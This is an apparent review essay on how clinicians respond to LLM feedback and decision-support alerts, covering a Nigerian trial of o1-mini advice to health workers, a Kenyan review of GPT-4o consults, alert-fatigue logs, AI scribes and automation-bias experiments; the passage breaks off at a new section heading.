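The study ran in two private clinics from January to May 2025 with 21 community health extension workers. These workers train for three years, mainly in outreach and basic care, and may be the main provider in a rural public clinic. A worker questioned and examined each patient, then wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and drugs.

The software sent this note to OpenAI's o1-mini. *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025), the trial's registry entry, identifies the model as the September 2024 release. The model was instructed to respond as a senior doctor in two or three short, direct sentences. These could cover mistakes in the diagnosis or treatment, serious risks, tests to add or drop, and further questions for the patient. The health worker then revised the plan or left it unchanged.

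The patient then saw the doctor, who took a fresh history and provided all the treatment. Research staff offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection to patients with relevant symptoms. That evening or the next day, the doctor read the test results and rated the health worker's two plans without knowing which was the revised one.

The study included 660 patients. For the first few weeks a software fault always put the original plan first, so the researchers discarded those ratings. That left 491 patients with a correctly randomised order, and the main analysis of ratings covers 450 of them.

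Comparing two plans for the same patient rules out differences between patients as an explanation for the results. But no group of health workers revised their plans without the LLM, so its measured benefit includes any improvement from simply taking a second look. Health workers who knew that feedback was coming may also have taken less care over the first plan, which would inflate the measured benefit further.

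### Many revisions, little improvement

After the feedback, health workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of notes, the tests in 33% and the prescriptions in 54%. In 95% of visits, they said the feedback had helped them provide better care, and they reported an error in only 0.5%. But reporting an error required a written explanation, and 10 of the 18 who answered an exit question agreed that the feedback had contained errors.

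The on-site doctors saw much less benefit. The intervals here are approximate, calculated from the published standard errors:

| On-site doctor's judgement | Original plans | Change after feedback, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment not completely appropriate | 64.2% | −0.9 (−4.0 to 2.2) |
| Diagnosis missing | 42.6% | 0.0 (−1.8 to 1.8) |
| Diagnosis wrong or unnecessary | 18.6% | +0.2 (−2.2 to 2.6) |
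| Medicine missing | 38.3% | −2.5 (−4.9 to −0.1) |
| Medicine wrong or unnecessary | 20.8% | +0.4 (−2.1 to 2.9) |
| Care instructions missing | 41.1% | −2.2 (−4.4 to 0.0) |
| Risk of long-term harm | 8.6% | −0.9 (−1.9 to 0.1) |

The second row is the most relevant to reasoning. Health workers changed their diagnoses in four notes out of ten, but doctors found a diagnosis missing exactly as often as before. The interval excludes a fall of more than about two percentage points. When the researchers compared the diagnoses directly, the health worker's plan lacked at least one of the doctor's diagnoses in 73.0% of cases before the feedback and 72.8% after it.

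When doctors judged which plan would do less harm, they rated the plans equal in 51% of cases and split the rest almost evenly. The number of tests they considered unlikely to be useful rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

The doctors correctly identified the revised plan in 58% of the cases where they guessed, slightly better than chance. They tended to give higher ratings to plans they believed were AI-assisted, which suggests that dislike of AI did not lower the revised plans' ratings. Adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results.

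### What the laboratory tests found

Laboratory tests provide a check that doesn't depend on a doctor's opinion of the plan. This table shows how many patients each plan would have tested:

| Patients | Original plan | Revised plan | On-site doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 with malaria | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| 560 without malaria | 300 | 278 | 129 |
| 15 with a urinary infection | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 339 without a urinary infection | 25 | 38 | 11 |
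| 49 with anaemia | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 400 without anaemia | 37 | 60 | 16 |

The "without" rows include people who had no relevant symptoms and never took the test. The feedback reduced malaria testing, which was the aim of the model instructions. For the other two conditions, it added 36 tests that would have been negative and helped find only two more cases. The rate of wrong treatment across the three conditions fell from 7.4% to 7.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

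The revised plans lost one malaria case because a health worker misunderstood the model's output. It recommended confirming a positive malaria test before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

These results also show that the on-site doctors are an imperfect standard, so a health worker whose plan became more like the doctor's did not necessarily get closer to the right answer. The doctors tested far more selectively than the health workers, but they would have missed 6 of the 15 malaria cases and 45 of the 49 anaemia cases. Research staff found those 45 with a fixed checklist of symptoms, such as a month of tiredness, but had to test roughly 300 adults.

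### Academics liked the revised plans better

Three academic doctors from Kano also reviewed the notes for 59 of the patients, with two of them rating each case. They saw much more improvement than the on-site doctors did in the same patients:

| Change after feedback, in points (95% interval) | Academics | On-site doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Plan contains an error | −15.8 (−24.4 to −7.2) | −3.6 (−13.0 to 5.8) |
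| Short-term harm | −12.5 (−21.1 to −3.9) | −5.0 (−17.2 to 7.2) |
| Risk of long-term harm | −8.4 (−13.5 to −3.3) | −6.5 (−14.3 to 1.3) |
| Plan judged the less harmful of the two | +25.4 (12.5 to 38.3) | −7.1 (−30.4 to 16.2) |

The evidence that notes mislead anyone who has not met the patient is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose these 59 patients because the on-site doctor had rated the original plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently, so they are not typical. In a rough test, the two panels' disagreement about errors could be due to chance (p = 0.06), though their disagreement about which plan was less harmful is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.02). The academics also had the on-site doctor's notes and the test results, so they knew about some of what the health worker had missed.

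When the researchers read through the cases, much of the disagreement seemed to concern high blood pressure. The paper's example of the model's feedback includes advice to recheck a reading of 163/107 and to reconsider naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure. The academics gave more credit than the on-site doctors did for changes to such patients' care. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the on-site doctors may have doubted that these patients would benefit from more treatment. The model's instructions classed high blood pressure as a low priority unless the patient had signs of severe heart disease, so the on-site doctors' view was apparently close to local policy. The two panels may have disagreed about which care is worth giving, as well as about what happened in the visit.

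In the World Bank version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that LLM support for frontline health workers is not yet a public health priority in poorer countries. That conclusion is fair for this tool, but much stronger models have since replaced o1-mini.

### Good advice and bad advice

To find out why the feedback helped so little, the researchers had a newer model, GPT-5, sort the recommendations it contained. There were 3.76 per patient, despite the instruction to be brief. About 53% would have brought the health worker's note closer to the doctor's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest were unclear. Health workers followed 34% of the recommendations.

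The published averages also show how often health workers followed each kind of advice:

| Subject of the recommendation | Number per patient | Followed when it led towards the doctor's note | Followed when it led away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 0.97 | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 0.92 | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 0.64 | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 1.16 | 24% | 23% |
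| All | 3.76 | 37% | 34% |

Overall, health workers were barely more likely to follow the helpful recommendations than the unhelpful ones, so having them check the output provided little protection here. They did better with prescriptions and advice to patients, but they could hardly tell useful tests from useless ones.

The history and examination row is the closest this study comes to level two. These recommendations were the most common and the most likely to lead towards the doctor's note (63%), yet health workers followed them least. Health workers need the patient to ask a new question, but they can change a prescription at the keyboard. However, GPT-5 judged which recommendations they had followed by comparing the two versions of the note, so it could not tell whether they had gone back to the patient.

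The model also did not comment on most of the differences between the health worker's note and the doctor's. *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides by the same team, reports 3.7 such differences per patient in a preliminary analysis. The model made a pertinent suggestion about fewer than 10% of these, and health workers acted on it in only 3%. Most of the differences would have remained even if health workers had followed every suggestion.

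### Giving the model a better history

One possible explanation is that the model had a poor history, since it could read only what the health worker had asked about and written down. To test this, Abaluck and colleagues built an artificial note for each patient that paired the doctor's record of symptoms and examination findings with the health worker's diagnosis and plan. They then ran the same model on these notes with the same instructions.

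Advice on laboratory tests improved. Recommendations that led towards the doctor's choices rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and those that led away fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Advice on prescriptions hardly changed. Even with the doctor's findings, the model made more than one recommendation per patient that led away from the doctor's note.

Missing information therefore seems to explain only a small part of the poor advice. The test probably understates the importance of missing information, because doctors also leave things out of their notes. The model could also still see the health worker's diagnosis, which may have influenced it, as the clinician's answer seemed to influence the chatbot in the experiment by Everett and colleagues. The test changed only what the model read, so it can't show what would have happened if the health worker had gathered the same information and thought about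 it.

### Plans that nobody carried out

The study's biggest limitation is that the health workers knew their plans would not be used. They had less reason to study the feedback carefully, and no patient was pressing them for an antibiotic. Most planned to treat only if a test was positive. They might not do this in ordinary practice, so the study may have underestimated unnecessary treatment and any effect of the tool on it.

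Patients also told their story twice. The researchers asked them to repeat everything to the doctor, but they may have remembered more or explained it better the second time. This would make the health workers look worse than they were. It would not bias the comparison between the two plans, because the health worker wrote both before the doctor saw the patient.

The setting may also matter. The study took place outside the malaria season, and health workers at these clinics are better trained than average. In 77% of visits, they said they would normally have referred the patient to a doctor. A tool might help more with the routine cases they usually handle, or less if they already handle those well.

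### Scoring the reasoning in a note

Medical educators have tried to judge doctors' thinking systematically from their writing. Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, used part of a scale called Revised-IDEA to score hospital admission notes written by doctors in training at New York University and the University of Cincinnati. One score measures whether the note lists specific possible diagnoses in order of priority, and another measures how well it explains the reasons for and against them. Both range from 0 to 2.

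The GP's note on the man with back pain names only "mechanical back pain", so it would probably score 0 for its list of diagnoses. If she added "Most likely mechanical, given onset after lifting. Cauda equina syndrome less likely, given no bladder symptoms", the note might earn full marks on both scores, even if she had never asked him about his bladder.

Human raters agreed well on these scores, with coefficients of 0.77 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. Software also did fairly well. The best New York model would correctly rank a note with full marks for explanation above one without full marks about 85% of the time, and the figure in Cincinnati was 75%. For the list of diagnoses, the best method in Cincinnati was a simpler program that picked out named diagnoses and the words that ranked them, then applied a fixed rule. Because software can produce the score this way, the score depends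 heavily on the form of the note.

Schaye and colleagues sensibly want to use the scores to give trainees feedback, because a doctor who has to explain a diagnosis may notice that the explanation is weak. The scores are less suitable for testing an LLM checker. A clear explanation is at least some evidence of clear thinking when a doctor writes without help, but it is much weaker evidence once software has suggested what to add.

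Other scoring methods have similar limits. *Assessment of Clinical Reasoning During a High Stakes Medical Student OSCE* describes a tool whose developers removed the items on metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) because they could not represent it in a patient note. A 2025 review, *Transformation and articulation of clinical data to understand students’ clinical reasoning*, found 21 studies that assessed students' written work partly by its use of key concepts and professional vocabulary.

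### Comparing notes with what happened

Doctors' notes can differ greatly from what happened during the visit. In the emergency departments that Berdahl and colleagues studied, doctors documented questions about a median of 14 body systems, while recordings supported 5. Observers confirmed 53.2% of the examination entries they could check. Most unconfirmed entries were about parts of the body that had little to do with the patient's complaint. For patients with abdominal, urinary or genital symptoms, observers could not confirm 3 of 55 abdominal or genital examinations, compared with 27 of 33 ear, nose or throat examinations.

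This is reassuring about the findings that doctors consider important, but less so about prompts, which often cover things the clinician didn't think worth checking. Clinicians may be most likely to fill in those entries without checking.

Reviewers may also give a flawed note high marks. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) compared 49 notes with transcripts of the visits. Nearly half of the notes contained information that the transcript did not support, and only 15 fully covered the medical problems that patients had raised. Yet reviewers who had the transcripts gave the notes an average accuracy score of 4.0 out of 5. Reviewers with only the notes would have had even less reason to mark them down.

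This could distort a trial. In one study covered by *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, records had a median sensitivity of 60% and a median specificity of 90%. Suppose GPs ask about bladder function in 50 of every 100 back pain visits. At those rates, the question would appear in 35 notes, 30 from visits where the GP asked it and 5 from visits where the GP didn't. Now suppose a reminder leads GPs to record 90% of the questions they ask, but also to type an answer in 20% of the visits where they didn't ask. The question would then appear in 55 notes, and the trial would report a gain of 20 percentage points even though GPs had asked no more patients about bladder function.

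Actors who pose as patients can separate these effects. In *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020) sent actors with hidden recorders on 217 visits to 59 primary care clinicians in New Jersey. Some of the actors complained of back pain. The researchers classified each expected task by whether the clinician did it and whether the clinician recorded it. Clinicians then received feedback on both their care and the accuracy of their notes. The share of expected care they provided rose from 46% to 56%, and the share of tasks they recorded without doing fell from 18% to 16%. The study had no control group for this comparison, but its measurements could distinguish clinicians who asked more questions from those who only wrote more down.

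## Record reviews, usage logs and interviews on how clinicians respond

Actors and hidden recorders are expensive, so most evidence on how clinicians treat prompts in daily work comes from saved notes, click logs and interviews, which cost less. These sources can cover far more visits than a trial, but they usually lack a control group. They also mainly show what clinicians typed, clicked or remember, which is not quite the same as what they thought about.

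### A review of the first AI Consult

Clinicians pressed the button for version 1 of AI Consult in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations (46.8%) between July and September 2024. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 Kenyan doctors to review 1,469 of these visits. The reviewers compared the note as it stood when the clinician pressed the button, GPT-4o's response and the final note. The sample included only visits where the clinician had chosen the "comprehensive consult", the longest of the four kinds of advice.

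The reviewers rated 86% of responses as helpful and 99% as at least mostly in line with local guidelines. But in 917 visits (62%), they found no change to the note that they could trace to the advice. They found minor changes in 358 visits and major changes in 194.

| Part of the note that changed | Visits | Share of all 1,469 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment plan | 436 | 30% |
| Possible diagnoses | 184 | 13% |
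| History or examination | 131 | 9% |
| Follow-up plan | 129 | 9% |
| Investigations | 98 | 7% |

Clinicians changed the history and examination part of the note in fewer than one visit in ten, although the comprehensive consult was meant to point out gaps there. Some of those changes involved going back to the patient. After GPT-4o flagged a child's chronic soiling, the clinician examined the child, added a diagnosis and started treatment for constipation. But clinicians revised treatment more than three times as often as history. Similarly, the Nigerian health workers followed advice on prescriptions more often than advice on questions and examinations.

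These counts could be too high or too low. A clinician could press the button with the note half written, so some of the changes that reviewers credited to GPT-4o may be ones she was about to make anyway. She might also read the advice, ask the patient a new question, get a normal answer and type nothing, in which case the reviewers would have recorded the visit as unchanged.

GPT-4o also invented or misread something in 50 responses (3.4%). In 14, it got a drug name or abbreviation wrong. For example, it read "FGC", which Penda's clinicians use for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". A rarer kind of mistake matters more for documentation gaps. One response said a patient had no signs of dehydration when the note didn't mention hydration, so a clinician who copied that sentence would have recorded a finding that nobody had made.

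### Did clinicians follow bad advice more readily than good?

The reviewers judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained harmful advice, and that 67 of the final notes fully or partly reflected it. They also judged that GPT-4o had reduced a risk in the clinician's original note in 118 visits. (The paper's abstract calls all 118 risks "fully mitigated" and gives them as 12.1% of amended notes. According to the main text, the advice removed the risk in 67 visits and reduced it in 51, and 12.1% is the figure for the 67 alone.)

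From these counts, Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that clinicians are more likely to follow harmful advice than beneficial advice, which would be a serious problem for any tool of this kind.

The 58% is 67 out of 115. The 22% appears to be 118 out of the roughly 540 notes that contained a risk to begin with, whether or not GPT-4o had said anything useful about it. The 540 is itself uncertain, since the reviewers' answers to one question imply 547 risky notes and their answers to another imply 666. A fairer calculation would count only visits where GPT-4o gave helpful advice about the risk. The risk fell in 118 of those visits and the clinician did not act on the advice in the other 362, so clinicians acted on it in 25% of them, which is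 only slightly closer to 58%.

A bigger difficulty is that acting on advice was defined differently for good and harmful advice. Clinicians counted as acting on good advice only if they changed course and so reduced a risk, but they counted as acting on harmful advice if it was reflected in the final note. When Agweyu and colleagues later audited the 37 responses with the most serious problems, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician who ignored such a response would still appear to have adopted it. Clinicians usually did nothing in response to advice, which counted as rejecting good advice but could count as accepting bad advice.

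This could explain the whole gap. Suppose clinicians follow 25% of all advice to change something, good or bad, and that a share *e* of the harmful responses simply endorse the clinician's own plan, which then stays in the note. The share of harmful advice reflected in final notes would be:

*e* + 0.25(1 − *e*)

This equals 58% when *e* is 0.44 (about 51 of the 115 responses). The audit suggests that a share that large is plausible, but it covered only the 37 major cases, so the true share could be much lower. The reviewers' ratings are public, and counting how many of the 67 notes were among the 917 unchanged ones would largely settle the question.

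The claim that clinicians prefer bad advice has not been proven yet. It is more plausible that they are poor at telling good advice from bad, because the Nigerian health workers followed helpful and unhelpful recommendations at almost the same rate. The judgements of harm are also shaky, since a single reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 major cases and many of the 37 turned out to be matters of opinion. Penda followed up the visits with harmful advice and found no patient who had been harmed by it.

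### What clinicians asked for when they had a choice

Version 1 took time to catch on. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o and colleagues report that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024. Clinicians could choose what kind of help they wanted, so the logs also show what they valued:

| Request | Share of 75,519 uses |
|---|---|
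| A short summary of what to do better | 61% |
| A management plan for the diagnosis | 23% |
| The comprehensive consult | 15% |
| "How's my documentation?" | 0.3% |

Penda added the documentation check only in September, so the last figure slightly understates how often clinicians chose it, but even that month it made up just 1% of uses. Penda had introduced it because all the other advice depended on the quality of the notes. Clinicians evidently disagreed, or didn't want to spend time in a busy visit finding out what their notes lacked.

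A more basic problem with a button is that clinicians must suspect they need help before they press it. Clinicians told the researchers that they might skip the tool when a case looked familiar. The GP who saw the man with back pain thought he had a routine strain, so she would have had no reason to press the button. Obong'o and colleagues expect overconfident clinicians to underuse any tool they have to activate themselves, which is partly why version 2 runs automatically. British primary care staff seem to want something similar. In *‘In the Midst of Every Crisis, Lies Great Opportunity’*, one imagined a nudge such as "Have you considered X, Y, Z?" But this was a hope for future software, and people often like interruptions less once they experience them.

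Penda's clinicians rated 31% of the responses they received, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs up. Yet in the record review, which covered only one of the four kinds of advice that clinicians rated, most responses changed nothing. A clinician may like a response because it agrees with her, so a thumbs up is very weak evidence that the advice made anyone think again.

### Time, trust and local fit

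The same researchers interviewed or held group discussions with 42 staff, mostly clinical officers, from eight of the clinics. Nine thought the tool might lengthen consultations because of the extra typing and the wait for an answer. One compared using it to keying "one plus one" into a calculator. But 13 said it saved time because they no longer had to walk to another room to consult a colleague. The results of the two studies of version 2 also differed, and visits were clearly longer only in the rollout.

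Saving clinicians the walk to a colleague may have a drawback that nobody has measured. A colleague who hears about a puzzling patient can ask about anything the clinician left out, or come and see the patient, but Version 1 could use only what was already in the record.

Seven staff recalled being sceptical at first or afraid that the tool would replace them, and said training and help from colleagues had changed their minds. Their remaining complaints were mostly that its advice was poorly suited to local practice. GPT-4o recommended drugs they could not get in Kenya and tests that clinics like theirs rarely do, and its advice on fluids for dehydration differed slightly from the national protocol. Four people had seen it misidentify medicines, such as a local cough syrup that it identified as an antibiotic.

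These complaints can be accurate even though reviewers found nearly all the advice consistent with local guidelines, because the reviewers' figure includes responses that were only "mostly" consistent. A response that recommended a single unavailable drug could pass, and the clinician may remember that drug. Agweyu and colleagues suspect that such lapses reduced clinicians' trust in the tool enough that they later ignored good advice. This explanation is reasonable, but it rests on what clinicians said about themselves. Researchers have not yet used the logs to check whether clinicians who had received more ill-fitting advice later followed less of the tool's advice.

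The staff interviewed were discussing a tool that their employer had built and promoted, although outside researchers from PATH chose the participants. Twenty participants said the tool gave them useful insights or feedback on diagnosis, history taking or treatment, but the study did not measure whether they took better histories.

### When reminders pile up

Version 1 responded only when asked, whereas conventional reminders appear automatically. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed three and a half years of logs from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community health centres in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about vaccines, screening and other recommended care, and accepted 19% of them. The typical clinician also received about 1,000 warnings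 a year about drug interactions and allergies, and accepted almost none.

Ancker and colleagues wanted to separate two explanations for alert fatigue. Clinicians might be overloaded, with too many messages to pick out the useful ones, or they might become desensitised, so that a given message affects them less the longer they have been seeing it.

The usage logs are more consistent with overload. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder (95% interval 18% to 40%). A rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient was associated with a further 10% drop in acceptance. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference.

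A 30% drop is large enough that sending more reminders could lead clinicians to act on fewer of them in total. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit and, at an acceptance rate of 19.4%, would act on 62 reminders in every 100 visits. If one more reminder per visit lowers the rate to 13.6%, she would act on 57, and with two more, on 49. This assumes that the extra reminders cause the drop. The study compared different clinicians, and although it adjusted for how many illnesses their patients had, those who received more reminders may have differed in other ways.

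The evidence against desensitisation is weaker. Only six new reminders had been running long enough to follow over time. Acceptance of one clearly fell, but that reminder was for flu vaccination, and more patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by later in the season. Six reminders are too few to rule out a gradual loss of attention, especially among clinicians who already received thousands of others. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

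When clinicians had overridden a reminder once, they overrode 88% of later reminders for the same patient that year, compared with 52% when they had accepted the first one. They may have stopped reading the reminders out of fatigue, but a clinician could also reasonably dismiss a reminder in April because the patient had refused the vaccine in March. The log entries would be the same in both cases.

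### What an override can mean

Override rates vary widely in recent logs. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined the Mayo Clinic's hospital alerts from the first half of 2023. Of about 1,500 interruptive alerts, 11 produced nearly half of all overrides, and several of those 11 concerned documentation gaps. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers.

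| Alert | Times shown | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Home medicines not verified (Mayo) | 303,166 | 99% |
| Allergies not verified (Mayo) | 101,397 | 98% |
| Possible suicidal thoughts, shown to nurses (Mayo) | 141,431 | 98% |
| Blood transfusion record incomplete (Mayo) | 117,186 | 96% |
| High blood pressure with kidney disease | 1,243 | 60% |
| Painkiller and genes | 2,361 | 37% |

The Mayo Clinic's own experts mostly attributed the 99% override rate to the alerts rather than to inattention. The home-medicines alert appeared when a doctor opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished with it, so the doctor was usually right to override it. The transfusion alert required details that staff could not complete during the visit. An old entry for depression on the problem list could set off the suicide alert, whatever had brought the patient to hospital, and the alert gave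 the nurse no action to take. This is more troubling because the alert concerns a red flag, and a nurse who has learned to dismiss it may also dismiss it for a patient who is suicidal. The explanations come from the experts, and Al Wahsh and colleagues did not check individual overrides against patients' records.

The blood pressure log shows that clinicians can override an alert without ignoring it. They had to choose a reason for each override, and in 650 of 742 cases (88%) they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are all sensible responses to a high reading, and repeating the measurement is a level-two change, even though it appears in the log as a failure. But some clinicians may have picked whichever reason was quickest to click.

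Clinicians accepted the painkiller warning 60% to 66% of the time in every year from 2020 to 2024, so its effect shows no sign of fading. Whether the warning gave them new information mattered much more. They accepted 96% of warnings when the patient had no earlier record of such a drug, but 40% when the patient had already had one, perhaps because the patient had taken it without trouble. Fatigue alone can't easily explain this difference, since the same kind of message appeared on the same screens in both cases.

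A log can therefore show that a message appeared, what the clinician clicked, and whether the pattern changed over time, but not whether she read the message or was right to dismiss it. The time clinicians spend on a message is a rough clue to how closely they considered it. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took up about 71 hours, or roughly five seconds each, which is enough time to read a line of text but not to reconsider a diagnosis.

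Interviews can supply some of the missing reasons. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a chart, because they had opened it to do something else. They valued alerts about things that are easy to forget. One participant said "there's no fatigue involved there" because the alerts were so poor that staff had stopped relying on them. By the usual definition this is the most advanced form of alert fatigue, but a survey that asked clinicians how tired they were of alerts would miss it. Interviews also depend on clinicians noticing their own lapses, and they are unlikely to remember a correct warning they never took in.

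### AI scribes that listen to the visit

An AI scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the note, so it could produce much better prompts than software that checks only the note. If the GP had asked the man about his bladder but forgotten to write down his answer, the scribe could add it from the recording without bothering her. It could also suggest the question before he left the room if she had not asked it.

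That depends on the scribe recording the conversation accurately. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* cites one study in which 70% of draft notes contained at least one error, and another in which 26.3% of the key clinical details were missing or wrong. A scribe that omits a patient's remark about numbness creates a new documentation gap, and the clinician may not notice it if the rest of the draft reads well.

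Researchers have so far evaluated scribes mainly as a way to save time. Tan (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, reports that observers in Singapore timed nine clinicians over 169 consultations. With the scribe, documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per visit, and the share of the consultation that clinicians spent in eye contact with the patient rose from 70% to 77%. Consultations were about as long as before. Clinicians who look at the patient more may also listen better and ask more, but the observers did not record what clinicians asked.

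Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, examined six published evaluations of scribes in everyday use and found that none had assessed clinical reasoning. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, a study of an English pilot, describes earlier evaluations as mostly short and concerned with efficiency and satisfaction. None of this work measures what happens when a scribe also prompts for a missing question or detail, and no published field study seems to.

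The closest available evidence is the Spanish simulation by Cusacovich and colleagues. The doctors rated the live suggestions 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness, but this rating does not measure how often they asked a suggested question.

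## Over-reliance, missed cases and changes in skill

Usage logs rarely show how clinicians respond to wrong advice, because usually nobody knows at the time that the advice is wrong. Researchers can study this in experiments by deliberately giving clinicians some wrong advice.

### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in 2025. In the trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on using LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could look at GPT-4o's recommendations if they wished, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors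 into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

| Average score | Correct advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points per affected case.

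However, the trial compared wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice. A doctor who spotted and ignored the wrong advice, and did as well as she would have alone, would still score lower than one who was shown the correct answer. So the 14-point difference combines the loss of good help with the harm of being misled, and the trial can't separate the two. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a simulation study of 223 health professionals, did include an unaided baseline and reports that wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy significantly below it.

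Inexperienced clinicians seem most vulnerable to over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
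|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

Contrary evidence doesn't always correct over-reliance either. In two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians trusted an AI system's mistaken classifications even though they had the information to override them. In the second experiment, they failed to notice that the treatment they were judging did not work.

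Doctors may also be poor at telling good suggestions from bad. In the Spanish simulation by Cusacovich and colleagues, displaying the tool's leading suggestion raised agreement with it by about 17 percentage points when it was wrong and, based on the published counts, by 18 points (from 64% to 82%) when it was right. The counts are small, but the result fits the Nigerian study, where health workers followed helpful and unhelpful advice almost equally often.

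### When the tool raises no alarm

A note checker can also mislead clinicians by missing a problem. In the best-known experiment on this, which predates LLMs, 120 Australian medical students in their last two years prescribed for nine invented patients (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*). Each patient's list included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. For three patients the software did no checking, for three it flagged the dangerous drug, and for three it missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one instead. Students could open a standard drug reference at any time. The researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check.

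| Student's error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Failed alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Working alone, students caught about half of the dangerous drugs. When they thought the software was checking but it failed, they caught fewer than a quarter.

The software could still be worth having. If it misses a share *f* of the dangerous drugs, students will miss 8.3(1 − *f*) + 77.8*f* per cent of them, which is better than 49.1% if *f* is below about 0.59. But this assumes that students behave the same way however often the software fails. Lyell and colleagues warn that people are worse at catching the failures of highly reliable systems, so a better tool may do more harm each time it fails.

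The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about the effect of a missing alert. Whenever the software missed the dangerous drug, it also raised a false alarm about another one, so students may have assumed they had found the problem and stopped looking. For patients without alerts, the researchers told students that nothing was checking their work and advised them to use the reference, which may have made them unusually careful.

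When AI Consult finds nothing important, it shows a green tick rather than staying silent. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the term "AI Omission Trust" for treating the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is safe. They argue that this tendency grows as clinicians come to trust a tool, and that its harms are hard to trace because the record shows only that the clinician missed something. They have not tested this hypothesis.

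Clinicians can reasonably be somewhat reassured when no alert appears. In the worked example of 1,000 patients, a patient without an alert had about a 1 in 224 chance of serious illness, compared with 1 in 100 before the check. That reduction is hardly enough to justify leaving out the question about bladder function.

Complete dependence on a tool can even be worthwhile if the tool is good enough. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, clinicians who read images with AI recorded no lesion that the software had not flagged, yet they missed only 1.2% of lesions, compared with 13.6% without AI.

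No published experiment seems to have directly tested over-reliance on an LLM note checker by withholding a warning about a serious gap and counting how many clinicians notice the gap themselves. The audit in the Kenyan randomised trial covered only red alerts, many of which clinicians ignored.

### How well LLMs notice what is missing

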